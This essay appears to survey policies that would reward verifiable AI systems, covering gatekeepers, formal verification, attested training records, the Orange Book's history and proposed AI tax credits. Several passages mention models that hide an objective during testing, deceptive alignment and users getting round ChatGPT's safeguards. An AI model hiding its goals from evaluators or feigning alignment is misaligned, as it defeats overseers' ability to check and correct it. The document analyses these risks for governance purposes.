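# Policies that reward verifiable AI architectures with access or market advantages

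## What makes an AI system verifiable, and how a policy can reward it

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, which consist of very large sets of numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusts until the system performs well. Today's leading models are all opaque, meaning that people can test their behaviour but cannot yet reliably read the internal reasons for it. A verifiable architecture is a system designed so that an outsider can check a stated property of it by reading its internals, checking a proof or auditing records. A reward is any access or market advantage that a policy gives to systems that pass a verification test. Several policy proposals would give verifiable architectures rewards that opaque models do not get, such as a government contract or protection from lawsuits.

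Customers choose frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) mainly for what they can do, and a system that is easier to check may do the job worse. The performance gap is how much worse it does the buyer's own task than the best opaque system available, and few buyers will accept a large gap in order to be able to check the system. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) finds a precedent in cars. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, which fitted the industry's belief that safety does not sell. Arbel draws a more hopeful moral, because Volvo bet on safety three years later and built a brand on it. A policy could give buyers a reason besides capability to choose a checkable system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that proofs every side can check let human parties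 coordinate with little trust. If this also holds for AI systems that bargain with one another, they might come to favour checkable designs without any policy.

A system can only be verified against a specification, which is an exact statement of what it must or must not do. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The usual alternative is behavioural evaluation, which tests a model by its outputs alone. It is cheaper and works on any model, but no quantity of good test results can rule out a hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) bases its case on this point, but accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower matters such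 as demographic bias or whether a model has a particular skill. Testing also misses some ordinary misuse. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### Internals, actions and records

An outsider can look for verifiable properties inside the model, in its actions as they pass through a checked component, and in the record of how its developer trained and ran it. These options differ considerably in cost and, above all, in whether the model can remain opaque, but policy writing often describes them all with the same words, such as "transparent" or "trustworthy".

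Interpretability is the degree to which people can read and explain a model's internal computation. For example, a concept bottleneck model is a network that has to pass its reasoning through a layer of concepts that people defined in advance. One that reads medical scans first scores each scan for named features that a radiologist would recognise, then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. The radiologist can see which features drove the result, correct a score that looks wrong and watch the diagnosis change. This is transparency in the strict sense, but only for part of the model, because the step from the image to the scores is still an ordinary neural network. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the older distinction between transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and explanation after the fact, where another method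 produces an account of a decision the model has already made. Such an account can sound sensible and still be wrong about the cause.

An opaque model by definition fails a test of its internals, but the line between opaque and transparent models is not sharp, because researchers can already detect particular signals inside large models. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. That is impressive, but the probes need access to the weights and activations, which independent checkers do not normally have, and finding a known signal is much easier than showing that nothing dangerous is there. Orgad and colleagues call the problem of showing that something is absent largely unsolved, even for models whose weights anyone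 can download.

Checking actions is a separate task, and a company can already do a simple version of it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, gives the example of a tool that pays refunds. Only a user called John may use it, and only for refunds of $500 or less. The rule sits between the AI agent (a model that acts by calling software tools) and the refund tool, so it blocks a $5,000 refund whatever the agent proposes. AWS adds on its security blog that this kind of control scales only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. The refund example also shows, apparently by accident, how hard it is to write the rule correctly. The English requirement allows a refund of exactly $500, but the code requires an amount below 500, so even a perfect checker would wrongly refuse it.

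A gatekeeper, a stricter version of the same arrangement, is a verified component that lets an untrusted model act only when there is a proof that the action meets the specification. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses the term somewhat more broadly, for an AI system whose job is to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a plan satisfies the specification, from enforcement, which determines what happens if it does not. A gatekeeper has to do both before the action takes effect.

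*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a working system close to this idea. In its test case, an agent must send the public part of a private report to one person, Alice, once. Before the agent starts, the application requires that the text come from a tool that strips out the confidential fields and that the address come from a designated directory, and it allows only one attempt. A small program then checks each call before it reaches the mail tool. The program is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and the paper proves properties of the functions that actually run. The checker rejects the raw report, and it rejects a second attempt even if the first failed. The proofs cover only the checker, so the user still has to trust the Python code that passes calls to it, the tool that strips the report, and the rules themselves.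 The checker enforces only the rules it is given, so when the rule about the text's source was left out, other public material could go to Alice.

An AI system can be verifiable even if nobody understands the model inside it. Guaranteed safe AI, the most ambitious programme of this type, gives a system a quantitative safety guarantee, derived from a world model (a mathematical description of the system's effects on its surroundings), a specification and a verifier that checks every output before it is released. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code, and not the system or even the proof.

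A black-box model can also have a well-kept training record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed record can contain: the versions of the datasets, the training code, the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the exact model file, so a supplier cannot attach a good record to a different model. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), which assumes that the models themselves are black boxes, a neutral platform captures these facts during training, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account. A buyer could use such a record to check, for instance, whether a developer trained its model on the questions of an exam that it later passed. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes an append-only chain of records that lets a checker test whether a given piece of data was used in training.

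The developer need not publish its data or weights either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In one design, the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later query the committed data and weights. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses the term "attested training" for cryptographic proof that a model was produced with particular code, data and a particular amount of computing. Aguirre also says that oversight of computing could rely on usage data from the chips, without access to the model. Such records cannot show why a model gave a particular answer.

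A policy that rewards checked actions or good records lets developers keep their strongest opaque models, so the performance gap may be small. Some gap will remain, because a gatekeeper will sometimes block legitimate actions, which makes the product worse. A policy that rewards readable internals forces developers to switch to a different model and accept the full performance gap.

### The ladder of rewards

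Somebody has to decide who has passed. Certification is a finding by an authorised body that a system meets a published standard, and most of the proposals depend on it or on something like it. What a pass is worth varies enormously. From the weakest reward to the strongest:

1. Purchasing preference. Public agencies favour systems that pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from 2025, would have US agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes work and count opacity as a cost when they compare bids.
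2. Tax credit. Private buyers pay less tax if they use a certified system. Arbel's illustration is a credit of 10 per cent per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually bill.
3. Safe harbour. This is legal protection from some or all liability, given in return for meeting a stated condition. Aguirre would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm whether or not anyone can show fault, and would return them to ordinary fault-based liability if they can show that the system is safe and controllable.
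4. Permission to sell. A system that does not pass stays off the market. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should deploy only through gatekeepers, though by May 2026 its director Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, judged timely international consensus on this less likely.
5. Permission to train. The developer may not even build the system above some limit on computing. Aguirre proposes such a cap, which an international agency could raise if it judged that safe, for example on the strength of provable guarantees.

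The rewards are ordered by how much of a developer's business depends on passing the test. A purchasing preference affects sales to one large customer, while a tax credit affects sales to every taxpaying buyer in the country. A safe harbour is worth whatever the developer expects to lose in court without it. That may be a very large sum, or almost nothing for a firm that expects no lawsuits, so placing it in the middle is a matter of judgement. The last two rewards put at stake all the revenue from a market, or the product itself, so they also do the most damage if the test is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns governments against enacting rules that rely on verification mechanisms still in need of research, because nobody can enforce them.

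### When a developer would switch

Suppose a company sells an opaque model and could offer a verifiable system in its place. Let *p* be the chance that the new system passes the test, *V* the value of the reward, *L* the revenue that the company loses to the performance gap, and *C* the cost of building and verifying. Switching pays if

*p* × *V* ≥ *L* + *C*

The chance of passing, *p*, multiplies only the left-hand side, because the company bears the lost sales and the costs whether it passes or not. If the test is vague, developers cannot tell in advance what will pass, so *p* falls and the government has to offer a larger reward to get the same effect. The preference for interpretable systems proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' memo faces this problem, because it needs some ranking of interpretability, which the memo acknowledges is currently hard to define.

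The costs on the right can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety tax" for the extra expense that tempts developers to skip a safety measure, and expect that formal methods could lower it over time. The early specifications and tools would be expensive, but later systems could reuse them, whereas thorough testing costs roughly the same for each new model. *L* depends partly on the reward. Under a tax credit, a verifiable system still competes with opaque ones. Under a strict permission to sell, opaque rivals are excluded from the market, and the developer loses only customers who would rather go without or buy abroad.

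There is a further condition, and it is easier to overlook: an opaque model must not be able to earn the same reward more cheaply. Let *q* be the chance that the company's existing model gets through the test and *K* the cost of getting it through. The verifiable system is the better choice only if *pV* − *L* − *C* is at least *qV* − *K*, which rearranges to

(*p* − *q*) × *V* ≥ *L* + *C* − *K*

The reward's effect is now proportional to *p* − *q*, which measures how well the test distinguishes the two kinds of system. If both are equally likely to pass, the left-hand side is zero however large the reward is, and the developer builds the cheaper kind.

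Several existing or proposed standards could reward AI systems that are not verifiable. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee certain systems be able to "correctly interpret" the output, but it sets no standard for how faithful the interpretation must be. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a saliency map, a picture of which parts of an input seemed to matter most, technically satisfies this wording but gives no solid grounds for a claim about the model's reasons. Arbel reports that scores on safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so a certificate based on them would tend to go to the strongest opaque models. Aguirre's proposed safe harbour is deliberately open to systems that are small, weak, narrow or passive, as well as to those with safety guarantees, so a developer could qualify by limiting an opaque model instead of building a provable one. That would still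 serve Aguirre's aim of keeping dangerous combinations of abilities off the market, but it weakens the incentive to build verifiable architectures.

Whether an opaque model behind a gatekeeper is another leak depends on what the government wanted from the policy. If it wanted to stop forbidden actions, the combination is a verifiable architecture and has earned its reward, but if it wanted to know why the model does what it does, the developer has received the reward without providing that explanation. Seth and Sankarapu expect the pull towards easy evidence to persist because commercial speed, national competition and the convenience of simple tests all favour it, and because a law that accepts such evidence becomes the model for the next one. They present this as a reasonable expectation, not a proven mechanism.

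## The Orange Book: rewarding provably secure computers, 1983–1999

The United States has already tried to create a market for verified computers by promising to buy them. In 1983 the Department of Defense published a ranked set of security classes for commercial systems. The top class required vendors to supply a mathematical proof about the system's design. The reward was a purchasing preference, which the Federation of American Scientists' memo now proposes for interpretable AI. Evaluators awarded the top class four times between 1984 and 1998.

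Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, spread in the 1960s. This created a problem for the armed services, which wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without clearance also used. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), an Air Force panel reported in 1972 that test teams had succeeded every time they tried to get round an existing system's controls, and that the lack of a secure shared machine was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed a security kernel, a piece of software through which every attempt to read or write data has to pass. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse completely. The rest of the system could then stay untrusted, much as a gatekeeper lets an AI model stay opaque.

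At first the government paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the strategy so that vendors would build security into their ordinary products and government experts would grade the results. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, by Steven Lipner, is the fullest account of what followed. Lipner writes partly as a participant, since he worked on the early research and later managed a product meant for the top class.

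Before the scheme started, *Trusted Computer Systems* (Turn, 1981), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned that the government could not provide enough demand on its own and that private companies would have to buy secure systems too. Turn called the situation "somewhat circular", because buyers would appear once there were products, and vendors would make products once they saw buyers. Turn hoped that a credible case for buying secure systems might give vendors the extra incentive to make them.

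### Seven classes and a proof

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book after its cover, became a formal military standard two years after its first publication. It has seven classes, each of which includes the requirements of the one below:

- D is for systems that went through an evaluation and failed to reach any higher class.
- C1 separates users from one another's data and lets them decide who may see their files.
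- C2 adds individual logins and an audit log, so that an administrator can trace each action to a person.
- B1 adds labels such as "Secret", and access rules based on them that ordinary users cannot override.
- B2 extends those rules to every part of the system and requires a formal model of the security policy. The vendor must also look for covert channels.
- B3 requires a security core that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse and test.
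- A1 has the same functions as B3 and adds formal verification of the design.

A covert channel is a way to leak information through something that nobody designed for communication. For example, a program with access to secrets can keep the processor busy until a chosen moment, and a second program can read a message from when it gets its turn. Developers could not remove all such channels without slowing the machine for everyone, so the Department of Defense set rough limits. It considered a leak rate above 100 bits per second high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a rate below one bit per second acceptable in most settings.

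For A1, the vendor first wrote a mathematical model of the security policy and proved that it was consistent and sufficient. The vendor then wrote a formal specification of what the security core does and had to show that it was consistent with the model, using machine-checked methods wherever tools existed. Next, the vendor had to show that the hardware and software matched the specification, though an informal argument was enough for this step. The vendor also had to use formal methods to search for covert channels.

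The proof therefore covered the design but not the running program. Early drafts had a further class, A2, for proof of the code, but the drafters dropped it as beyond the state of the art. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate, based on one early project, that trained specialists could verify two to six lines of code per working day, and that fewer than 200 such people existed. At that rate, a security core of 50,000 lines would have taken one expert roughly 30 to 100 years. (Proof of code became practical for some small systems much later, for instance in the Pentagon's HACMS programme.) Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem-proving software, called the official acceptance of design proofs "nonsense", arguing that a program deserves no trust until somebody has shown that it implements the verified design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs of code are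 irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in designs. Both points are sound, but even by Neumann's argument, an A1 rating was evidence of a well-examined design and fell well short of proving that the computer was secure.

The drafters deliberately chose a single scale, though some of their colleagues wanted vendors to pick separate requirements for features and for assurance to suit the intended use. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, the evaluation centre's former chief scientist, gives the deciding argument, which was that procurement officers know how to specify purchases but cannot judge rival technical ideas, so they need a simple ranking. They could then write "B2 or higher" into a tender and consult a published list of rated products. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National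 Security Agency, would evaluate products free of charge.

The Center expected vendors to get their existing products rated at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then begin the serious work at B2 and above as customers came to want it. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". The plan assumed that commercial buyers would also want the military's labels and pay for them.

### Twenty ratings by 1990

A committee of the US National Academies examined the results in 1990. The first column of figures below comes from *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the committee's report, and the second totals the yearly figures in Lipner's table.

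| Class | Systems rated by late October 1990 | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 4 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 |
| B2 | 2 | 6 |
| B1 | 3 | 28 |
| C2 | 13 | 32 |
| C1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 76 |

The later figures slightly overstate the scheme's success, because some products were evaluated several times as new versions came out. Even so, only 15 of the 76 evaluations were above B1, the highest class for which an informal description of the security policy was enough.

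The two best-known products near the top of the rating scale did poorly in the market. Multics, an operating system that MIT and its partners had designed for security from the start, earned a B2 rating in 1985, but by 1990 its vendor was preparing to discontinue it. SCOMP, a Honeywell communications computer, became the first system to reach A1, also in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating might expand the market by 5 per cent at best compared with B3, so Honeywell gave up the formal work and aimed for B3. Since A1 adds no functions to B3, the 5 per cent is roughly an estimate of how much proof alone would expand the market. It is one company's guess about one product, but few firms have ever had reason to make such an estimate.

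### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, a major computer maker, spent most of the 1980s on a system meant to earn an A1 rating. Its engineers Paul Karger and Steven Lipner thought of the project in 1981, after a security conference. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, a 1990 paper by Karger, Zurko and others on the team, describes a security kernel that makes one of Digital's VAX computers behave like several separate machines. Each virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system and its applications, and the kernel controls what passes between them. One virtual machine could hold secret data and another unclassified data on the same hardware.

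The design was meant to keep the performance gap small by letting customers keep their software. Digital had considered the usual alternative, a new kernel running an imitation of its VMS operating system. Developing that would have cost about as much as developing VMS itself, and Digital would have had to update the imitation whenever VMS changed. Karger and colleagues write that these costs were too high for the "limited market" for A1 systems, so the company expected little demand even while it was choosing a design.

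VMS first ran on the prototype in July 1984, but extremely slowly. The team moved to faster hardware and improved the kernel until, on a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers did their own work on it. Depending on the task, the kernel delivered between 30 and 90 per cent of the capacity of ordinary VMS. A buyer who valued security might have accepted a 10 per cent loss, but at 30 per cent capacity would have needed about three machines to match one running ordinary VMS.

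Verification was useful but expensive. The team estimated that its formal specifications would run to about 12,400 lines, and writing them had already exposed several bugs in the kernel. A1 also had requirements for distribution, so Digital designed tamper-evident seals for the hardware and planned to ship the software and the program that checked it separately, so that a thief would have to intercept both.

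Customers began full field tests in late 1989, and the tests went well, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, by then the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling was a better business decision than living with an unprofitable product. Some members of the team disagreed, believing there were enough potential users. Lipner had several reasons. The VAX models that the kernel ran on were near the end of their life, and were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers had complained. US export rules for B3 and A1 systems would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. Most importantly, many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations, so fewer of them had the problem that the kernel solved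 so well. Digital knew how to fix most of this, but did not believe that sales would ever repay the cost.

The government's failure to pay for a finished product it had asked for was only part of the problem. Some of the market disappeared for reasons unrelated to security policy. But nine years is a long time in computing, and MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which building and evaluating a demonstrably secure system made it expensive and out of date by the time it went on sale. Buyers then chose something newer and cheaper, and the small remaining market raised the cost of each unit further.

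### Why the reward did not arrive

Agencies that nominally required rated products often bought unrated ones. The National Academies found that they tended to buy whatever was available, did the job and fitted the equipment they already had, and that vendors without rated products had not noticeably lost sales. Sybase, for instance, spent about five years on a database designed to meet B1. The Air Force adopted it unrated for a system that tracks military airlift, while the criteria for rating databases were still in draft. Even at the Center, Schaefer recalls, nobody could persuade the director or most of the office chiefs to use any commercial product on the Center's own list of rated products.

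Strict requirements also tended to disappear from tenders. In 1989 the National Academies' committee collected a sample of 30 tenders, of which 13 specified government security standards and five contained no security requirements. Vendors could object that a strict requirement limited competition, and the Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming machines were available. Schaefer describes a similar case at B2. After Multics received its rating, a procurement officer noticed that no other product could qualify in time, declared the requirement anticompetitive and refused to allow it. Any purchasing preference for a new kind of product has the same serious flaw. The first vendor to qualify pays for verification but may be unable to benefit under procurement law until a competitor also qualifies.

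Some buyers made the opposite mistake and demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough. At least one asked for A2, which did not exist, so that its system would not become obsolete. Schaefer and colleagues tried to persuade customers to accept lower classes. At the time, the list had no products above B2.

Even a vendor that did everything right could receive its rating too late. By 1990 the Center was completing about five evaluations a year. A typical product took three to six years from development to release, and evaluation came late in that cycle, so newer technology had often superseded the product by the time the rating came out. "We don't speed things up," a member of the Center's staff told the National Academies' committee. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, spent five years in detailed evaluation before it received its A1 rating in 1991. The Center eventually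 found a way to extend ratings in the lower classes to new versions without repeating the whole evaluation, but during Schaefer's time there it could not agree on how to do this at B2 and above. Delay cost vendors all the more because, by the National Academies' account, they could charge extra for a new security feature for only a year or two before customers expected it as standard.

Vendors also could not be sure what the criteria meant. The drafters had worked together for years and took their vocabulary for granted, but the evaluators were often recent graduates who had only the text. An early draft named real products as examples for each class, but later versions left them out. IBM's RACF, an access-control program that the draft had named as an example of C2, was rated C1 in 1984. Lipner remembers that the discussion centred on whether a new file might contain data from a deleted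 one, while Schaefer says that IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off the audit log. Schaefer also believes that one of the draft's examples for A1, a secure version of an IBM system, would have received a D. It met the requirements for architecture and proof, but its kernel could not identify which individual was using a shared virtual machine, and a system that failed a requirement of a lower class got no credit for meeting those of a higher one.

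When a question arose, the Center issued an interpretation, which could take anywhere from weeks to years. Interpretations worked like case law, and they always seemed to add requirements. Evaluators began to demand detailed design documents at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required very little, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers never used. Evaluators and vendors argued over such matters in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community feels may be relevant to security. A vendor deciding in 1985 whether to aim for B2 had to estimate its chance of passing a test whose content would change before the product was ready. In the notation of the previous section, *p* was low and *C* had no clear upper limit.

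The last cause is the security model. The higher classes relied on rules named after David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who had formalised the military's handling of secrets. A user may not read anything above their clearance, and a program working with secret data may not write to a less secret file, because it might leak that data. The rules are clear and suit mathematical proof, but they are awkward to work under. Schaefer describes an earlier system with a related rule, which gave each new file the combined restrictions of everything its author had opened in that session. Users sometimes created a file, closed it, and found that they could not open it again. The Naval Research Laboratory tried the Bell–LaPadula rules on military email, and according to Lipner the result was almost unusable. Designers therefore added trusted programs that could break the rules, which weakened the guarantee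 that the proof was supposed to give.

Most companies had no clearances to enforce, so a proof that a system enforced them had little value to those companies. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering records than from reading them, and the Orange Book offered much less protection against alteration. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers would not use the mandatory controls. The private demand that Turn had thought essential therefore never came.

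The government did better with a secure telephone, the STU-III, in the same period. The National Security Agency involved vendors in the design. Five competed, and three brought products to market less than three years after the contracts were awarded. The price of secure voice and data equipment fell from over $10,000 a unit to about $2,000. In 1990 the Department of Defense bought several thousand of the telephones, most of them to lend to its contractors, because a secure telephone is useful only if the person at the other end has one too. These vendors received orders, while the Orange Book offered vendors a place on a list. A telephone is an easier case, though, since it does one job and does not have to run a customer's existing software.

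### "C2 by '92"

By the late 1980s the Center had lowered its goals. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", a July 1987 directive required federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on every multiuser computer that held classified or sensitive information. Unlike the preference for higher classes, this was a requirement with a deadline, and most vendors responded by having their standard operating systems evaluated. Completed evaluations rose from four in 1990 to a peak of 17 in 1994, and Lipner says it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation.

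The C2 class came close to describing good commercial practice, which suggests that vendors had to change little to pass. The early draft's examples for C2 were add-on programs that IBM's mainframe customers could already buy, and one of them, ACF2, earned its C2 rating about three years before the directive. A rating could also apply only to a setup that most people didn't use. Microsoft's Windows NT held a C2 rating in 1996, but only for a machine with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled.

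Some evidence suggests that the policy worked. According to the National Academies, systems with no security features dominated the market in 1980, but by 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files. The committee reports a widespread belief that the directive increased the supply of C2 systems. The number of B1 evaluations also rose, and IBM planned to bring its main operating systems up to B1, although it was reluctant to go higher. Lipner, who is generally critical of the Orange Book, thinks the case for success is stronger here, but leaves open whether vendors would have added the same features anyway.

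The directive probably led slower vendors to add features that the better products already had sooner than they otherwise would have. That was worth doing, and it suggests that a modest requirement can work if it has a deadline and several firms can already meet it. The directive did nothing for verification, because C2 requires no formal model or proof, and a vendor could meet it with the kind of system that A1 was meant to replace. Vendors did not go on to seek higher ratings either. Lipner reports no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the change of emphasis. Demand for those classes had already failed by then, so the directive probably did not cause their decline, but it gave vendors a cheaper way to satisfy the government.

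### The Common Criteria

The Center evaluated only American products, and other countries responded with their own schemes. Several European governments agreed on a shared one, so a vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations. The Europeans also objected to how the Orange Book defined its classes. Any class that required strong evidence of correctness also required elaborate security functions, so a simple device that could be proved to do its one job correctly had no suitable class. The systems built to meet these requirements were also large. SCOMP's security core had about 10,000 lines of code, with as many again in trusted software outside it, and Digital's kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. Observers abroad thought this complexity was partly why even design proofs were so difficult.

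The Common Criteria, which governments signed in 1999, replaced both schemes and largely followed the European approach. A buyer or an industry can write a profile that states which functions a type of product needs, and choose separately how much evidence to require. The Orange Book had rejected this kind of choice for the sake of procurement officers. By about 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results. Schaefer dislikes the change, and argues that even sophisticated customers find it very hard to compare many slightly different profiles.

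For some years evaluators kept demanding extensive design documents and issuing interpretations. Independent researchers had begun publishing security holes in commercial software in the late 1990s, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. As early as 2005 some national schemes questioned whether the process worked. The members eventually concluded that examining products in detail brought no benefit, and moved to narrow lists of security features with tests that each one works. In early 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

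That record is strong evidence against relying on paperwork, but much weaker evidence against relying on proof. Most of the mainstream products that researchers were breaking into had passed at levels that required documents and tests, and too few A1 systems were in use for anyone to make the same comparison with them. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negatives appear to outweigh its positives, chiefly because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. In 2014 BAE Systems was still selling an updated SCOMP, which Lipner calls the only survivor of the high-assurance systems that the scheme was meant to encourage.

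## Government purchasing and tax credits for certified AI

A tax credit for certified AI could reach the private buyers that the Orange Book never attracted. Arbel combines such a credit with purchasing preferences, research subsidies and prizes, and calls the package "catalytic regulation" because it pays for safety instead of punishing its absence. Most of the package would reward safety work of any kind, including work on opaque models, and only part of it would favour verifiable architectures.

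### What Arbel proposes

Arbel proposes a tax credit for developers' safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs were approved over the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, so the credit mainly changed what they spent additional money on, and Arbel expects the same of AI developers. OpenAI, for instance, publicly promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but by Arbel's account the team received only 1 or 2 per cent.

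Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The tax scholar Narotzki lists the spending that would qualify for a tax credit: staff training in secure design, research on making systems behave as intended, testing against attacks, and interpretability tools. A company could therefore claim the credit without doing any work on interpretability.

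*AI Security Tax Incentives* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a similar credit at a rate of 25 per cent. On the group's website, Haykel explains the plan using the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. In this example, the developer pays no tax on $10 million of its income, an amount equal to a quarter of its research spending. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, that saves it about $2.1 million, or 5 per cent of what it spent. An ordinary 25 per cent credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

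Buyers would also get a credit. At Arbel's example rate of 10 per cent, a company that spent $1 million a year on a certified model would owe $100,000 less in tax. Certifiers would assess four properties: resistance to hostile inputs, safeguards against autonomous misuse, interpretability of the model's core reasoning, and resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. A 10 per cent credit might not make up for a large performance gap. It also would not help public agencies, which pay no income tax, or start-ups without profits, which have no tax to reduce. Haykel suggests refundable or transferable credits for developers that run at a loss, and the same solution would work for buyers.

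Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" under which firms that show leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance, and access to government data for safety research. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as a precedent. That programme ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, a much firmer promise than priority in purchasing. The Orange Book also offered priority, but agencies often bought unrated products anyway.

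A lab that publishes a new way to interpret models cannot stop its rivals from copying it, so Arbel would let the lab patent the method but require it to license the patent to everyone at a modest royalty. Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that they publish some of their safety practices or tools, and a public leaderboard to track who first solves recognised safety problems.

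Arbel argues that nobody can reliably fake prestige of this kind, and points to the Baldrige Award, a federal prize for quality in business. A study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the award, estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Another precedent is a voluntary workplace-safety scheme whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average. Because the scheme is voluntary, though, it may attract workplaces that were already safe.

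| Incentive | What earns it | Would it favour a verifiable architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Research credit | Spending on safety research | No, although research on interpretability counts |
| Usage credit | Buying a certified system | Partly, since one of the four criteria is interpretability |
| AI Safety Charter | A firm's record on safety | Only if the charter's criteria required one |
| Patent licensing | Inventing a safety technique | Indirectly, through royalties on methods of interpretation |
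| Medal and leaderboard | Research results | Only if the judges chose problems that require one |

### Reasons and objections

Arbel's main argument is that a senator can support a tax credit without voting to restrict American companies. This matters politically because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race with China and calls for removing regulatory barriers. The argument is plausible for the incentives in Arbel's essay, but the longer versions of the proposal also include penalties. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers, and the draft that Narotzki reviewed added surcharges for preventable risks to fund independent safety research. Developers would probably resist those measures as strongly as they resist ordinary regulation.

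The usage credit could also influence foreign suppliers. When the United States gave tax advantages to energy-efficient products, Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers redesigned their products to qualify, and Arbel expects foreign AI developers to do the same. The comparison depends on having a good test. A manufacturer can measure how much electricity its refrigerator uses before applying, and an inspector can take the same measurement, but nobody has a comparable measure of how interpretable a language model's reasoning is.

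Arbel accepts that the criteria are incomplete and would start with common-sense requirements, then revise them once or twice a year as research advances. But a developer that spends two years building an interpretable model would face two to four revisions before applying, which lowers its chance of passing. The first requirements would also probably cover what certifiers can already test from outputs, such as resistance to hostile inputs, and an opaque model can pass those tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports recognising leading safety practices in general, but notes that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science.

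Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales, so it is hard to tell whether a company has done safety research or commercial research. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to research subsidies. The reply is that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational and would risk their reputation. This answers only part of the objection, because a company can relabel work it would have done anyway without diverting any money. The companion article includes audits to catch this, and *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) suggests that the tax authority use its experience of judging ordinary research claims. Narotzki notes, however, that tax officials may lack the expertise to assess claims about AI.

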